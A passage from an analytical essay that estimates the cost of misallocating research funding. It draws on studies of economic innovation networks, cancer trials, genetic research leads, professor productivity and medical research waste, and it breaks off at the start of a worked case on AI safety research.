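and the budget equivalent is 41%. The field could lose 59% of its money and, with perfect allocation, achieve as much as it does now. Nearly all the damage comes from starving the first target, and the extra money for the third makes up very little of it.

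Moderate errors cause much smaller losses. If the field gave the same targets shares of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, its budget equivalent would be 98%. So a funder who has the shares roughly right gains little from refining them.

If a target gets nothing, the formula makes D infinite, however small the target's weight, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. That is absurd for most research, because past work and work in neighbouring fields usually mean that a target with no current funding doesn't start from nothing. An estimator can include that earlier and neighbouring work in xᵢ or choose a curve that stays finite at zero.

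### Gentler and steeper curves

The table keeps the actual shares at 10%, 30% and 60% and changes only how fast returns diminish. In the third and fourth columns, the weights stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so at equal funding the next unit is worth six times as much on the first target as on the third. In the last column, the ideal shares stay at 60%, 30% and 10% instead.

| Benefit grows with | Fall in value of next unit when funding doubles | Ideal shares, fixed weights | Budget equivalent, fixed weights | Budget equivalent, fixed ideal shares |
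|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (no diminishing returns) | 0% | 100 / 0 / 0 | 35% | 100% |
| √x | 29% | 78 / 20 / 2 | 40% | 62% |
| ln x | 50% | 60 / 30 / 10 | 41% | 41% |
| −1/x | 75% | 47 / 33 / 19 | 37% | 26% |

With fixed weights, the curve has a large effect on the ideal shares and very little on the loss. With fixed ideal shares, steeper returns make the same mistake far more expensive. In that case the budget equivalent is an average of the ratios sᵢ/wᵢ, weighted by the ideal shares wᵢ:

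budget equivalent = (Σ wᵢ(sᵢ/wᵢ)^θ)^(1/θ)

θ is 1 for the first row, ½ for the second and −1 for the last. As θ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−D). The steeper the curve, the more the average depends on the most underfunded target.

An estimator therefore needs to know what the assessors were judging. The choice of curve hardly matters in this example if they compared what the next grant would achieve on equally funded targets, but it can change the estimate by a factor of two or more if they named the right shares directly.

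### What ranking adds when money can be spread

The logarithmic case can also include the spread σ and the ranking accuracy ρ. Suppose a field has many targets with lognormal weights and funds them all equally. The loss is then D = σ²/2, so the budget equivalent is exp(−σ²/2), the median weight divided by the mean. With σ = 1.5, the budget equivalent is 32%.

Now suppose the field has scores with accuracy ρ and sets each target's share in proportion to its expected value, after pulling the estimates towards the average to allow for noise. Then

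D = (1 − ρ²)σ²/2

If the field skips that adjustment and takes its estimates at face value, the loss is D = (1/ρ² − 1)σ²/2, assuming that the errors are unrelated to the true values. The results for σ = 1.5 are:

| ρ | Adjusted estimates | Estimates at face value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 36% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 77% |

Funding targets in proportion to raw estimates is worse than funding them all equally unless ρ is above 0.71, much higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 that seems typical of research. The figures in the last column are tiny partly because logarithmic returns severely penalize near-zero funding, but overconfident scores would badly underfund good targets under any curve with steeply diminishing returns.

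Ranking also adds less when a field can spread its budget across targets than when it must pick a few and drop the rest. A ρ of 0.5 tripled the benefit of choosing at random when the field had to pick a few, but with a spread budget it only matches the benefit of equal funding with a 32% larger budget. A ρ of 0.25 matches equal funding with a budget only 7% larger. The case for spending heavily on prioritisation is therefore strongest in fields that can afford only a small fraction of their targets.

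### Early work that makes later work possible

An assessor who looks only at a target's direct benefits will undervalue research that matters mainly because other research builds on it. *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Liu and Ma, 2021) extends the logarithmic case to account for these links. The details and figures below come from the June 2024 draft.

In their model, an economy divides its scientists among sectors. Scientists work faster when the sectors they draw on have more knowledge, and their discoveries add to their own sector's stock. This knowledge improves the goods that people consume. A sector's ideal share of research reflects the direct value of its products to consumers plus the discounted value of all the later work that its knowledge speeds up, including work several steps removed.

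Liu and Ma's *Online Appendix* gives an example with three sectors. Knowledge flows from an upstream sector to a midstream one and then to a downstream one, and consumers value the products of all three equally. The best split of research resources depends on the *effective discount rate*, which is society's discount rate divided by the speed at which research spills over. A planner who cares only about the present gives each sector a third of the resources. At an effective rate of 1, the upstream sector gets 3.5 times as much as the downstream one, and at 0.1 it gets 30 times as much.

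For their main estimates, Liu and Ma use a discount rate of 5% a year and a spillover half-life of about four years, which give an effective rate of 0.29. At that rate, the ideal shares in the three-sector example would be 79%, 13% and 8%. A planner who ignored the links and funded the sectors equally would have a budget equivalent of 64%. In a simple market version of the model, where firms pursue profits and ignore what others learn from them, research follows consumer spending, which results in the same misallocation.

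### Research across whole economies

Liu and Ma mapped the real links between technology classes using more than 36 million patents from over 40 patent authorities. They measured how much one class depends on another by the share of its citations that go to that other class. They then used this network to calculate each class's *innovation centrality*, which is high when other central classes cite it heavily. A society with unlimited patience would set research shares equal to centrality, and one with no patience would set them equal to each sector's value to consumers.

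Centrality is very uneven. To maximise growth, the most central of the 131 classes should get about twice as much research as the fifth-ranked, ten times as much as the twentieth and 30 times as much as the fiftieth. Medical science, computing and basic electrical components, which include semiconductors, are the most central.

Liu and Ma then compared each country's research spending with its ideal allocation. In the US, classes that should get more money generally do. A line fitted through the actual and ideal shares has a slope of 1.11, close to the 1 that a perfect match would give. But individual gaps are still large. The class that includes semiconductors gets only about 55% of its ideal share, while telecommunications gets more than its ideal share.

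As in the simple case, the loss depends on D, the relative entropy of actual shares from ideal ones. Liu and Ma convert it into the permanent percentage rise in consumption that would be as good for people as moving to the ideal allocation:

| Country | Gain from the 2000 allocation | Gain from the 2010 allocation |
|---|---|---|
| US | 9.98% | 8.04% |
| Japan | 4.24% | 5.64% |
| China | 5.78% | 5.60% |
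| South Korea | 5.25% | 4.24% |
| Germany | 4.79% | 4.09% |

Each country's potential gain depends on how much it builds on its own research as well as how well it allocates that research. Japan has the most efficient allocation of the five, yet it could gain more than Germany. About 70% of citations in US patents go to other US patents, and Japan's domestic share is similarly high. China, South Korea and Germany build mostly on foreign knowledge, so misallocating their own research does less damage to their future research. The model also counts only benefits to the home country, so a country's ideal allocation ignores how its discoveries benefit other countries.

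The gains look modest, but they imply large losses of research effort. In the model,

ln(1 + gain) = 0.204 × ξ × D

where ξ, a number between 0 and 1, is higher for countries that rely more on their own knowledge. Even with ξ at its maximum of 1, the US gain of 8.04% implies a D of 0.38 and a budget equivalent of 68%. If 70% of citations in every class were domestic, ξ would be about 0.5 and the budget equivalent about 47%. Perfect reallocation would then be worth slightly more than doubling the country's research budget. The percentage gain in consumption is small because, in this model, even doubling all research would raise welfare by only about 7%.

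### How far to trust the estimates

The estimated US gain fell sharply between versions of the paper. In the abstract of their 2021 working paper, Liu and Ma put it at more than 19.6% just for reaching Japan's level of efficiency. The 2024 draft gives 8.04% for reaching the full ideal, although its conclusion still describes the 8% as the gain from matching Japan. The abstract of the version presented at a conference in May 2025, *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, also gives 8%. Liu now lists the paper as accepted by the *American Economic Review*.

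Part of the uncertainty comes from the 0.204, which Liu and Ma calibrated rather than estimated directly. They chose one of its components, how strongly productivity responds to knowledge, to agree with earlier growth models. Doubling that component would raise the US gain from 8% to nearly 17%. The 0.204 also depends on the assumption that past discoveries do not make further proportional improvements harder to find. The online appendix drops that assumption, which makes the multiplier smaller and moves the ideal allocation closer to what consumers value now. With a moderate value for the new parameter (0.3, chosen here for illustration), the same D would give a gain of about 4%.

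Citations are a weak measure of who learns from whom. In *Discussion*, her comments on the paper, Sojli (2025) objects that more than half of patents have no citations, that applicants keep citations to a minimum for licensing reasons, and that some choose them to attract a favourable examiner. She suggests measuring the similarity of patent texts instead.

Liu and Ma have some evidence that their network tracks real flows of knowledge. In US data, a sector produced more patents after the sectors it cites had been productive, but not after the sectors that cite it had been productive. A shared boom would have caused patents to rise in both cases. The result also held when they used only changes in research that tax rules could explain. These findings support the direction of the links, but they don't show that a class with 20% of the citations supplied 20% of the useful knowledge.

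Sojli also asks whether some sectors are central because of the nature of their technology or because they attracted investment and capable firms. If investment makes sectors central, following the calculation partly means funding sectors that have already been funded. Liu and Ma repeated the US analysis with a network built only from Japanese patents citing Japanese patents, and their findings held. This rules out a purely American feedback loop, but Japanese and American investors may have favoured the same sectors.

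The paper's robustness checks mostly show that the ideal shares correlate highly across different versions of the network and different discount rates. As with rankings, a high correlation does not guarantee a similar loss, because D depends on ratios between shares and a few badly underfunded classes can dominate it.

Errors in the spending data probably push the estimates up. D can never be negative, so random errors in the measured shares create apparent misallocation even when spending is allocated perfectly. If the measured shares were typically wrong by a factor of two, this alone would add about 0.24 to D, compared with a US total of between 0.38 and 0.8. Liu and Ma built their spending shares mainly from company accounts, which leave out public research and overrepresent large firms. Across countries, these shares have an average correlation of 0.74 with patent shares, so at least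 one of the two must measure research effort with substantial error.

Other omissions instead make the estimated loss too low. The model uses broad technology classes, so it misses misallocation within each class. It also measures benefit only by consumption, so its finding that there is too little research on waste and alternative energy leaves out the pollution that such research might prevent.

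Supply chains can also link research targets. *Production Networks and R&D Allocation* (Koike-Mori and Okumura, 2025) studies how supply chains shape firms' research, and treats market power and the way firms form business links as sources of misallocation. In the ten countries Liu and Ma checked, the correlation between citation links and supply links was only 0.19 to 0.41, so research that looks peripheral in one network may be central in the other.

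### Targets that must all be solved

Some targets are worth nothing alone. For example, researchers may need to develop a vaccine, find a way to produce it cheaply, and find a way to keep it cold before it helps anyone.

In an invented example, a field has six units of effort for three such problems, and each unit spent on a problem halves the remaining chance of failure. One unit gives a 50% chance of solving it, two units give 75%, and three give 88%. The table compares the case where all three solutions are necessary with the case where each solution is worth a third of the total by itself.

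| Units on each problem | Recovery rate, separate benefits | Chance of solving all three | Recovery rate, all three necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 94% | 33% | 78% |
| 4, 1, 1 | 86% | 23% | 56% |
| 3, 3, 0 | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Neglecting one problem removes 22% of the benefit in the first case and all of it in the second. An assessor who valued each problem separately would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

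When a group of problems must all be solved, effort is divided well if one more unit would raise each problem's chance of success by the same proportion. If two such problems have chances of 90% and 10%, adding five percentage points to the first raises the chance of solving both from 9% to 9.5%, while adding five to the second raises it to 13.5%. Effort should therefore tend to go to the problem least likely to be solved, unless it is so hard that the whole group is a poor investment. A funder should rank the group as one target, then divide the money within it.

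The logarithmic formula suits linked targets well if the value of the group is the product of the terms xᵢ^wᵢ. The logarithm of that value is Σ wᵢ ln xᵢ, and the recovery rate is exactly e^(−D). Giving nothing to one target makes D infinite and the recovery rate zero, which is correct for linked targets, although it was absurd for separate ones.

Omissions also become much more damaging. If success requires solving ten problems and each has an independent 90% chance of being on the priority list, the list includes all ten only 35% of the time.

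### Targets that substitute for one another

Two targets may instead be rival routes to the same benefit, so a second success adds nothing. Suppose a benefit is worth 100, one route to it has a 60% chance of working, and another has an independent 50% chance. An unrelated target is worth 32. On a list that values each target separately, the two routes rank highest, at 60 and 50. But funding both yields only 80, because the second route matters only in the 40% of cases where the first fails. Funding the better route and the unrelated target yields 92, so the list's top two have a recovery rate of 87%.

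The second route's true contribution is 20, and it would be smaller if both routes depended on the same doubtful assumption. If the second could work only when the first did, it would add nothing. A backup is most valuable when it would fail for different reasons than the first route, even if its chance of success is lower.

### Work that pays only above a threshold

Returns do not always diminish from the start. A clinical trial with too few patients may settle nothing, and a half-built telescope produces no observations. Suppose five targets each need 20 units of effort to produce a benefit of 10, and less than that produces nothing. A field that divides 60 units equally among them gives each target 12 and gets no benefit. This allocation still passes the equal-marginal-value test, because one more unit would add nothing to any target. Giving 20 units to each of three targets would produce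 a benefit of 30.

The marginal test is reliable only where returns are already diminishing. Above the threshold, a funder can still use it to decide how large a project should be. To decide whether to start a project, the funder needs its average value over its full cost. That average is misleading when returns diminish from the first unit.

Even a correct ranking by value per unit of cost can leave money unspent. A field with 60 units to spend could fund one project that costs 50 and is worth 100, or two projects that each cost 30 and are worth 55. The larger project ranks first because it offers 2 per unit, slightly more than the others. But funding it yields 100 and leaves 10 units, too few for either of the others, while the two smaller projects together yield 110. If unfinished work keeps its value, the field may do better by completing its targets one after another.

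## What studies of real fields have measured

Researchers who study real fields rarely calculate a recovery rate. They measure what they can from the records, such as missing clinical trials, late discoveries or lost years of life. Liu and Ma compared research spending across whole economies, but much of the other evidence comes from medicine and academic science, where researchers can follow individual diseases, genes and scientists.

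### Research spending and disease burden

The simplest approach compares what funders spend on each disease with the harm it does. Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe did this for 29 conditions in *The Relation between Funding by the National Institutes of Health and the Burden of Disease* (1999). NIH funding was not clearly related to how many people had a condition. It correlated with deaths (0.40) and more strongly with disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs (0.62), which explained about 39% of the variation in funding. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received more than their burden predicted, while peptic ulcer and chronic lung disease received less.

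The other 61% is not a measure of misallocation. By the 1990s, doctors knew that a bacterium caused most peptic ulcers and that antibiotics could cure them. Many people still had ulcers, but they needed treatment more than research, so a funder could reasonably have given the disease less than its burden suggested.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose returns are logarithmic and a disease's ideal share of the budget is proportional to its burden times its tractability, meaning the fraction of the burden that doubling the research would remove. Suppose also that tractability is lognormal with a spread of 1 and unrelated to burden. A field that funds diseases strictly by burden then has D = 1²/2 = 0.5 and a budget equivalent of 61%. An auditor who treated burden alone as the ideal would score that field at 100% and a perfectly allocated field at 61%.

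Differences in tractability are less likely to explain very large funding gaps. The 10/90 gap amounts to an 81-fold difference in research money per unit of burden. If tractability has a spread of 1, the chance that the first of two randomly chosen diseases is at least 81 times as tractable as the second is about 0.1%. With a spread of 2, the chance is about 6%. The gap is therefore fairly good evidence of neglect unless the diseases of rich countries are systematically easier to study, but it doesn't show how much health the world lost.

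Research on where trials take place has the same limitation. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a study of cancer trials and the least developed countries, found that funders had little interest in African countries. This lack of interest matters for treatments that must suit local needs and resources, but a drug tested elsewhere may also help African patients, so the number of local trials is a poor measure of the benefit lost.

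### Cancer trials that take too long

Comparing research with disease burden doesn't show whether a disease gets little research because funders neglect it or because nobody knows how to treat it. For cancer drugs, Budish, Roin and Williams found a way to separate the two explanations in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2013, revised 2015).

A company usually has to show that a cancer drug extends life. A trial can show this much faster in patients who would otherwise die within a year or two than in patients who are likely to live for ten years. Of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, a private company funded the one on advanced cancer, which took 3 years, and the US National Cancer Institute funded the one on early cancer, which took 18.

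Delay is especially expensive for companies because it shortens the time they can sell a drug under patent. A US patent lasts 20 years from the application date, and companies usually apply when they discover a drug, so every year of trials is a year less of protected sales. Managers may also give too much weight to quick profits. Society loses less from delay than the company does, because patients continue to benefit after the patent expires.

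Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for 201 groups of patients, divided by type and stage of cancer. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients with metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body), about 10% of whom survive for five years. Just over 6,000 enrolled patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. Only around 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials on average. Adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost made little difference.

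The economists tested two innocent explanations for this pattern. Early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities, or a public-spirited planner might also prefer quick projects.

For the first, they used leukaemias and lymphomas. Regulators often approve drugs for these blood cancers on the basis of a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement that stands in for survival, such as blood cell counts. Trials can then be short even if patients live a long time. Blood cancers with better survival did not have fewer trials. Those with very poor survival, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, had about as many trials as other cancers with equally poor survival, which suggests that blood cancers are not just easier to study. A lack of scientific opportunities is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

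For the second, they compared public and private funding. When the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer public trials and 13% fewer private ones. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, almost all were publicly funded, though the sponsor was missing for about half of all trials. All six drugs that US regulators had approved for preventing cancer had relied on publicly funded trials or on surrogate endpoints.

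The difference between 9% and 13% is the most direct evidence that companies' choices depart from what society would want, but it is an uncertain measure of how far. It overstates the bias if public funders deliberately fill the gaps companies leave, and understates it if they mostly test new uses for drugs companies have already developed, because those trials follow the companies' priorities.

Budish and colleagues also estimated how many years of life the long trials cost:

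1. For blood cancers, they fitted a line relating five-year survival in 2003 to five-year survival in 1973.
2. They used the line to predict what survival from other cancers would have been in 2003 if it had improved in the same way.
3. Actual survival was an average of 13.2 percentage points lower than the prediction.
4. In their data, going from 0% to 100% five-year survival adds 8.1 years of life, so a gap of 13.2 points is worth about 1.07 years per patient.
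5. Applying this conversion to each group's gap and multiplying by the number of US patients diagnosed in 2003 gives a total of about 890,000 life-years.

At $100,000 per life-year, the loss is about $89 billion for one year's patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, or about 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years. The interval is wide because the number of blood cancers is small, and it doesn't account for the possibility that outcomes for blood cancers improved faster for some other reason.

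MIT News presented the 890,000 life-years as the result of a lack of investment in longer-term drugs. Budish and colleagues warn against reading the figure as the size of the distortion, because faster trials would be valuable even if companies had chosen exactly as society wished. The calculation also does not subtract the cost of additional trials or the value of other research they might displace. It estimates what shorter trials could achieve, whereas estimating the cost of misordering would require comparing two ways of spending the same budget.

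The study of trials and the least developed countries reports evidence that it describes as contradictory. Companies mainly sponsored trials on breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and three of these have much higher stage III survival rates than stomach or liver cancer. But those cancers are also very common in the countries where companies sell most of their drugs. Budish and colleagues found the same relationship when they compared stages of the same cancer, which removes such differences. Their evidence that companies avoid long trials is much stronger than their estimate of the resulting loss.

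### When a promising lead stops the search

Fields can also neglect good targets because they already have a fairly good one. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues studied this in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024, revised June 2025), using a mathematical model, an experiment and records of genetic research. The name comes from the story of someone who searches under a streetlight because the light is there.

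In the model, several people each choose a project in each of two rounds. They know how common good and bad projects are, but not which are which. They take turns, so each can see what the earlier ones chose. After the first round, everyone learns what the chosen projects pay before choosing again. Any number of people can pick the same project, and each receives its full payoff.

In an invented example, five people choose among five projects. Each project has a 60% chance of yielding 0, a 30% chance of yielding 4 and a 10% chance of yielding 10. If nobody knows anything at the start, each person tries a different project in the first round, and everyone works on the best one in the second. A random project yields 2.2 on average and the best of five yields 6.15, so each person can expect about 8.35 over the two rounds. There is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one project yields 10,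 and if there is one, the group finds it.

Now suppose everyone learns at the start that a particular project yields 4. Anyone who tries an unknown project gives up 4 for an average of 2.2, a loss of 1.8. In return, they get a 10% chance of finding a project that yields 10 and gaining 6 more in the second round, which is worth 0.6 on average. So everyone chooses the known project in both rounds, for a total of 8 each, and the chance of finding a project that yields 10 falls from 41% to zero.

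The group has done badly even though everyone in it acted sensibly. If one person searched, it would cost that person 1.8 and give all five people a 10% chance of gaining 6, which is worth 3 in total. Each person would be better off if somebody else did the searching.

The fall from 8.35 to 8 understates the loss, because a set of projects that includes a 4 is slightly better than average. Five people who searched such a set without knowing where the 4 was would expect 8.62. The next table shows this fairer comparison for each kind of project someone might reveal.

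| Revealed project pays | How often | Payoff per person, hidden | Payoff per person, revealed | Chance of finding a 10, hidden | Chance of finding a 10, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 7.31 | 7.75 | 34% | 34% |
| 4 | 30% | 8.62 | 8.00 | 34% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 13.76 | 20.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 8.35 | 9.05 | 41% | 31% |

Revealing a random project lowers the chance of finding a 10 here, but it raises the average payoff because the gain from occasionally pointing everyone to the best project outweighs the harm from revealing middling ones. Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend delaying the release of intermediate results unless there is strong evidence of a high-value lead. In this example, a delay would help only if the result was middling, and hiding every result would leave people worse off.

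The harm also depends on how much the best project is worth. With the other numbers unchanged, a best project worth more than 16 would justify searching even alone. If it were worth less than about 9.3, taking 4 twice would beat the average result of a blind search. Between those values, settling for the known project is attractive to each person but bad for the group. The two-round limit matters too. A researcher who could use a discovery for four more rounds instead of one would gain 2.4 on average from searching and give up only 1.8. The temptation to settle may therefore be weaker in a long career than in the model, although waiting for someone else to search would still mean giving up less.

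To test the model, the researchers ran an online game in December 2024 with 180 participants recruited in Vienna. Groups of five chose among five mountains, each with a 60% chance of hiding a low-value gem, a 20% chance of a medium one and a 20% chance of a high one. In one version the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11. Compared with showing nothing, showing everyone a medium gem at the start lowered the group's earnings by about 5% and the share of unknown mountains it explored by 39 percentage points. In rounds with at least one high-value gem, the chance of finding one fell by 56 percentage points, from a level that the other results imply was close to 100%.

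The same mistake therefore looks more than ten times as large if the estimator counts top discoveries instead of earnings. The participants missed many of the best gems, but they earned a guaranteed 6 in both rounds, while those who explored often found only a 1. In a real field, the two measures would be closer if the best discovery were worth a hundred times as much as the middling one, although, judging by the model, people would then be more willing to look for it.

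Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three people to choose a mountain could profit from it, showing a medium gem no longer reduced earnings significantly. It still lowered the chance of finding the best gem, but by less, about 24 percentage points. When only the first person could profit, showing a medium gem made no difference to exploration, since everyone had to spread out anyway.

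### Early leads in genetic research

Geneticists may settle too early on which genes to study. Humans have more than 19,000 protein-coding genes, any of which might help to explain a disease, but Stoeger and Amaral note in *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes* (2022) that researchers rarely study genes that others have not already studied extensively.

Hoelzemann and colleagues use two rare disorders to illustrate how a moderately promising early finding can delay a discovery. In 1982, a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Researchers concentrated on that gene and did not identify the real cause, a gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause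 in 1991, eight years before the cause of Tangier disease, although the two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

To check whether this was a general pattern, the team used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They called a link a breakthrough if its score was in the top 10%, and middling if in the next 30%. They then sorted diseases by the best link researchers had found by 2000 and looked at what happened afterwards.

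The abstract and introduction report that diseases with a middling early lead were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than diseases with only weak leads, and that breakthroughs took an average of 2.8 years longer. The introduction gives the sample as 3,864 diseases. The tables in the same revision cover 5,519 diseases and show smaller effects of 10.5 percentage points and 1.7 years. These smaller figures are safer to use because the tables include the regressions that produced them, while the larger figures may be left over from an earlier draft.

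Both delays reduce a discovery's value modestly. If a discovery loses 5% of its value for every year it comes late, it loses about 8% with a delay of 1.7 years and about 13% with a delay of 2.8 years. Those percentages apply only to discoveries that researchers eventually make. If they never find the cause of a disease, all the value of that discovery is lost.

It is hard to tell whether the middling lead caused the delay. A disease might have a middling early lead because it has no single powerful genetic cause, in which case nobody missed anything. Among diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, those with middling leads still took longer to reach it. The researchers also followed each disease over time and found that the number of new genes explored per paper fell by about 24% of its average after the first middling discovery, with no sign of a decline beforehand. This is good evidence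 that a middling lead narrows the search, but a narrower search loses value only if there was something better to find.

The team also tried to isolate the effect by looking at genes that humans share with mice, which scientists often study first because the experiments are cheaper. For some diseases, more of these genes happen to be middling leads, which makes an early middling discovery more likely for reasons unrelated to scientists' judgment. By this estimate, such a discovery makes a breakthrough 60 percentage points less likely and delays it by 15.9 years.

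The mouse estimates are not comparable with the earlier figures, because they compare middling leads with weak and excellent ones together, rather than with weak ones alone. About 85% of that comparison group had already had a breakthrough by 2000, so it was bound to do much better. The method itself also has a problem, because if more of a disease's convenient genes are middling, fewer may be excellent, which would make breakthroughs rarer even if scientists searched perfectly.

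There is also little evidence that competition solves the problem in genetics. The estimated delays are almost the same for diseases with the fewest researchers and those with the most, at 2.5 and 2.3 years. A middling lead lowered the chance of a breakthrough by about 17 percentage points in the first group. The effect in the second group was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect.

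Another problem is that the database score depends partly on how many sources support a link, so a gene can score highly because many people studied it. The team found that higher-scoring genes also had more patents, drugs and citations in clinical research, so the score does measure something useful, but well-studied genes also tend to have more patents and drugs.

Data can also draw investment towards leads that turn out to be false. Tranchero, one of Hoelzemann's co-authors, studied how companies responded to genome-wide association studies, which scan many people's DNA for variants that are more common in those with a disease. These studies prompted corporate investment, but about a third of it went to false positives. Companies without expertise in the area reacted most strongly and were the most likely to make this mistake.

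The third of the money that went to false positives overstates what better judgment could have saved, because some of the false leads were probably reasonable bets at the time. The better performance of expert companies suggests that part of the loss was avoidable. The share of money spent on false positives also doesn't measure the share of benefit lost.

### Moving resources between researchers

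Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimate in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* that total scientific output could rise by about 160% if existing money and time went to the scientists who would use them best.

Nobody can count units of knowledge directly, so economists inferred researchers' productivity from how much salary they would give up for more resources. They used a survey that asked professors at about 150 major US institutions hypothetical questions about trading salary for research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding. If two professors have similar preferences and resources, the one who would give up more salary for the same grant presumably expects to achieve more with it. The economists used a model of how professors divide their time between research, fundraising and leisure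 to turn these answers into estimates of productivity.

Within a broad field, a professor at the 90th percentile is estimated to be about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Comparing people in narrower fields and controlling for other differences reduces the ratio to about 29. If productivity were lognormal, these ratios would imply spreads of 1.5 and 1.3. Those values are similar to the central range for research targets, but they describe variation between people.

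Bertolotti and colleagues calculated which allocation of funding and duties would maximise output, allowing professors to adjust how they spend their time. The best allocation would raise output by 160%, which implies that the present system achieves 38% of what it could. Under the actual allocation, total funding would have to rise by about 40% to get the same increase. If money had the same effect under both allocations, the best allocation could match present output with about 71% of the current budget. They attribute the difference between the 160% and 40% figures to a composition effect and to changes in professors' behaviour when their resources change. A funder deciding what reform is worth should use the 40%, which is already in terms of money.

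Neither figure measures the loss from misordered targets, because the model moves resources between professors without accounting for what they study. A field could follow the model's ideal allocation exactly and still have its most productive people working on unimportant problems, or it could have an excellent priority list and give most of the money to people who use it badly.

Part of the gain comes from research time. On average, professors' funding rises almost one for one with their optimal funding in the model, although the typical individual gap is still about $70,000. Research time follows the optimum much less closely, since a professor who should have one more hour than a colleague has only about 0.3 hours more. Closing that gap means moving teaching and administration to less productive researchers, and the model leaves out what students would lose if the best scientists stopped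 teaching them.

The estimates also depend on hypothetical choices. Professors may misjudge what they would give up, and those who overestimate their ability will look more productive than they are. The study uses the same productivity estimates to determine who should get the resources and to calculate how much output would rise as a result, so errors can create false gains, as in the refugee simulations. Bertolotti and colleagues checked for several kinds of bias and found that their estimates rise with publications, citations and grants, but they still describe their results as "plausible upper bounds".

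Even if the potential gain were real, it would be hard to achieve. The economists tried to predict which researchers had too few resources from their academic rank, their descriptions of their own research and their personal circumstances. This information explained only another 4 to 14 percentage points of the variation in resources. Women had about $10,000 a year less funding than was optimal in the model, roughly 10% of the average, but such patterns accounted for very little of the total misallocation. A funder with only an applicant's CV would therefore struggle to identify who should get more.

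### The claim that 85% of medical research is wasted

Perhaps the best-known estimate of lost research value comes from *Avoidable Waste in the Production and Reporting of Research Evidence* (2009), in which Iain Chalmers and Paul Glasziou argued that correctable problems waste more than 85% of the investment in medical research. Their estimate does not include the cost of studying the wrong questions.

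Chalmers and Glasziou considered four requirements. Research should address questions that matter to patients and doctors, use sound methods, reach publication in full, and produce a report that others can use. For each of the last three, they estimated that about half of research fails. If half of all studies survive each stage, the proportion that survives all three is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

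which leaves a loss of 87.5%, or "more than 85%".

They discussed unimportant questions as a form of waste but did not put a percentage on them, so the first requirement contributes nothing to the total. The closest figure, from the stage about methods, is that more than half of studies were designed without reference to systematic reviews of earlier work. Researchers who skip those reviews may spend money on a question that others have already answered, but they can also still ask a good question.

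The multiplication behind the 85% figure assumes that problems at one stage are unrelated to problems at the next. If the badly designed studies were also the ones that went unpublished and had unusable reports, the total loss would be only 50%. The calculation also treats each failed study as worthless and gives all studies equal weight. A trial with an incomplete report may still help doctors, and if important trials are more likely to be published, the share of value lost will be smaller than the share of studies lost. The figure is a reasonable warning that many studies have serious problems, but a weak estimate of lost benefit.

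A field could waste 85% of its research in this way and still have a perfect priority list. If every target lost the same proportion, the recovery rate would not change, because the actual result and the best possible one would shrink by that proportion. The two kinds of loss multiply. If a field's choice of targets has a recovery rate of 50% and 15% of its research is not wasted, the field gets 7.5% of the benefit it could get with perfect targets and no waste. Raising the recovery rate to 100% would double that benefit, and so would raising the share that is not wasted to 30%.

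### The estimates in their own units

These results can't be averaged or added together, because they count different things.

| What was studied | What went to the wrong place | Estimate | What the estimate counts | Main weakness as a misordering cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH funding for 29 conditions | Possibly money, between diseases | DALYs leave 61% of the variation in funding unexplained | Differences in spending | Ignores tractability and estimates no loss |
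| US cancer patients diagnosed in 2003 | Company trials, towards patients with short survival | 890,000 life-years, with a range of about 70,000 to 1.7 million | Years of life that shorter trials might have saved | Includes the benefit of speed itself and subtracts no research costs |
| Laboratory game | Choices, towards a known middling project | 5% lower earnings | Money earned by the group | Artificial payoffs and only two rounds |
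| The same game | The same | 56 points lower chance of finding the best option | Top discoveries | Gives no credit for middling results |
| Genetic research on diseases | Effort, towards middling early leads | 10.5 points fewer breakthroughs and a 1.7-year delay (16 points and 2.8 years in the abstract and introduction) | Discoveries and time | Some diseases may have had nothing better to find |
| Corporate investment after genome-wide studies | Money, towards false positives | About one third | Money invested | Judges some reasonable bets in hindsight |
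| US professors | Funding and research time, between people | 160% more output, equivalent to 40% more funding | Output in a model, and money | Contains no targets, relies on stated preferences and is an upper bound |
| Medical research in general | Studies with poor methods, no full publication or unusable reports | More than 85% | Share of studies | Puts no number on the choice of questions |

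## A worked case: AI safety research

AI safety is a difficult case for this kind of estimate because researchers disagree about which problems matter most, and nobody can measure in advance the outcome they care about, whether very capable AI systems will cause a catastrophe. But the field has an explicit priority list and some counts of where its effort goes, so an estimator can work through the steps in order and see which one limits the estimate.

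### A ranked list of research areas

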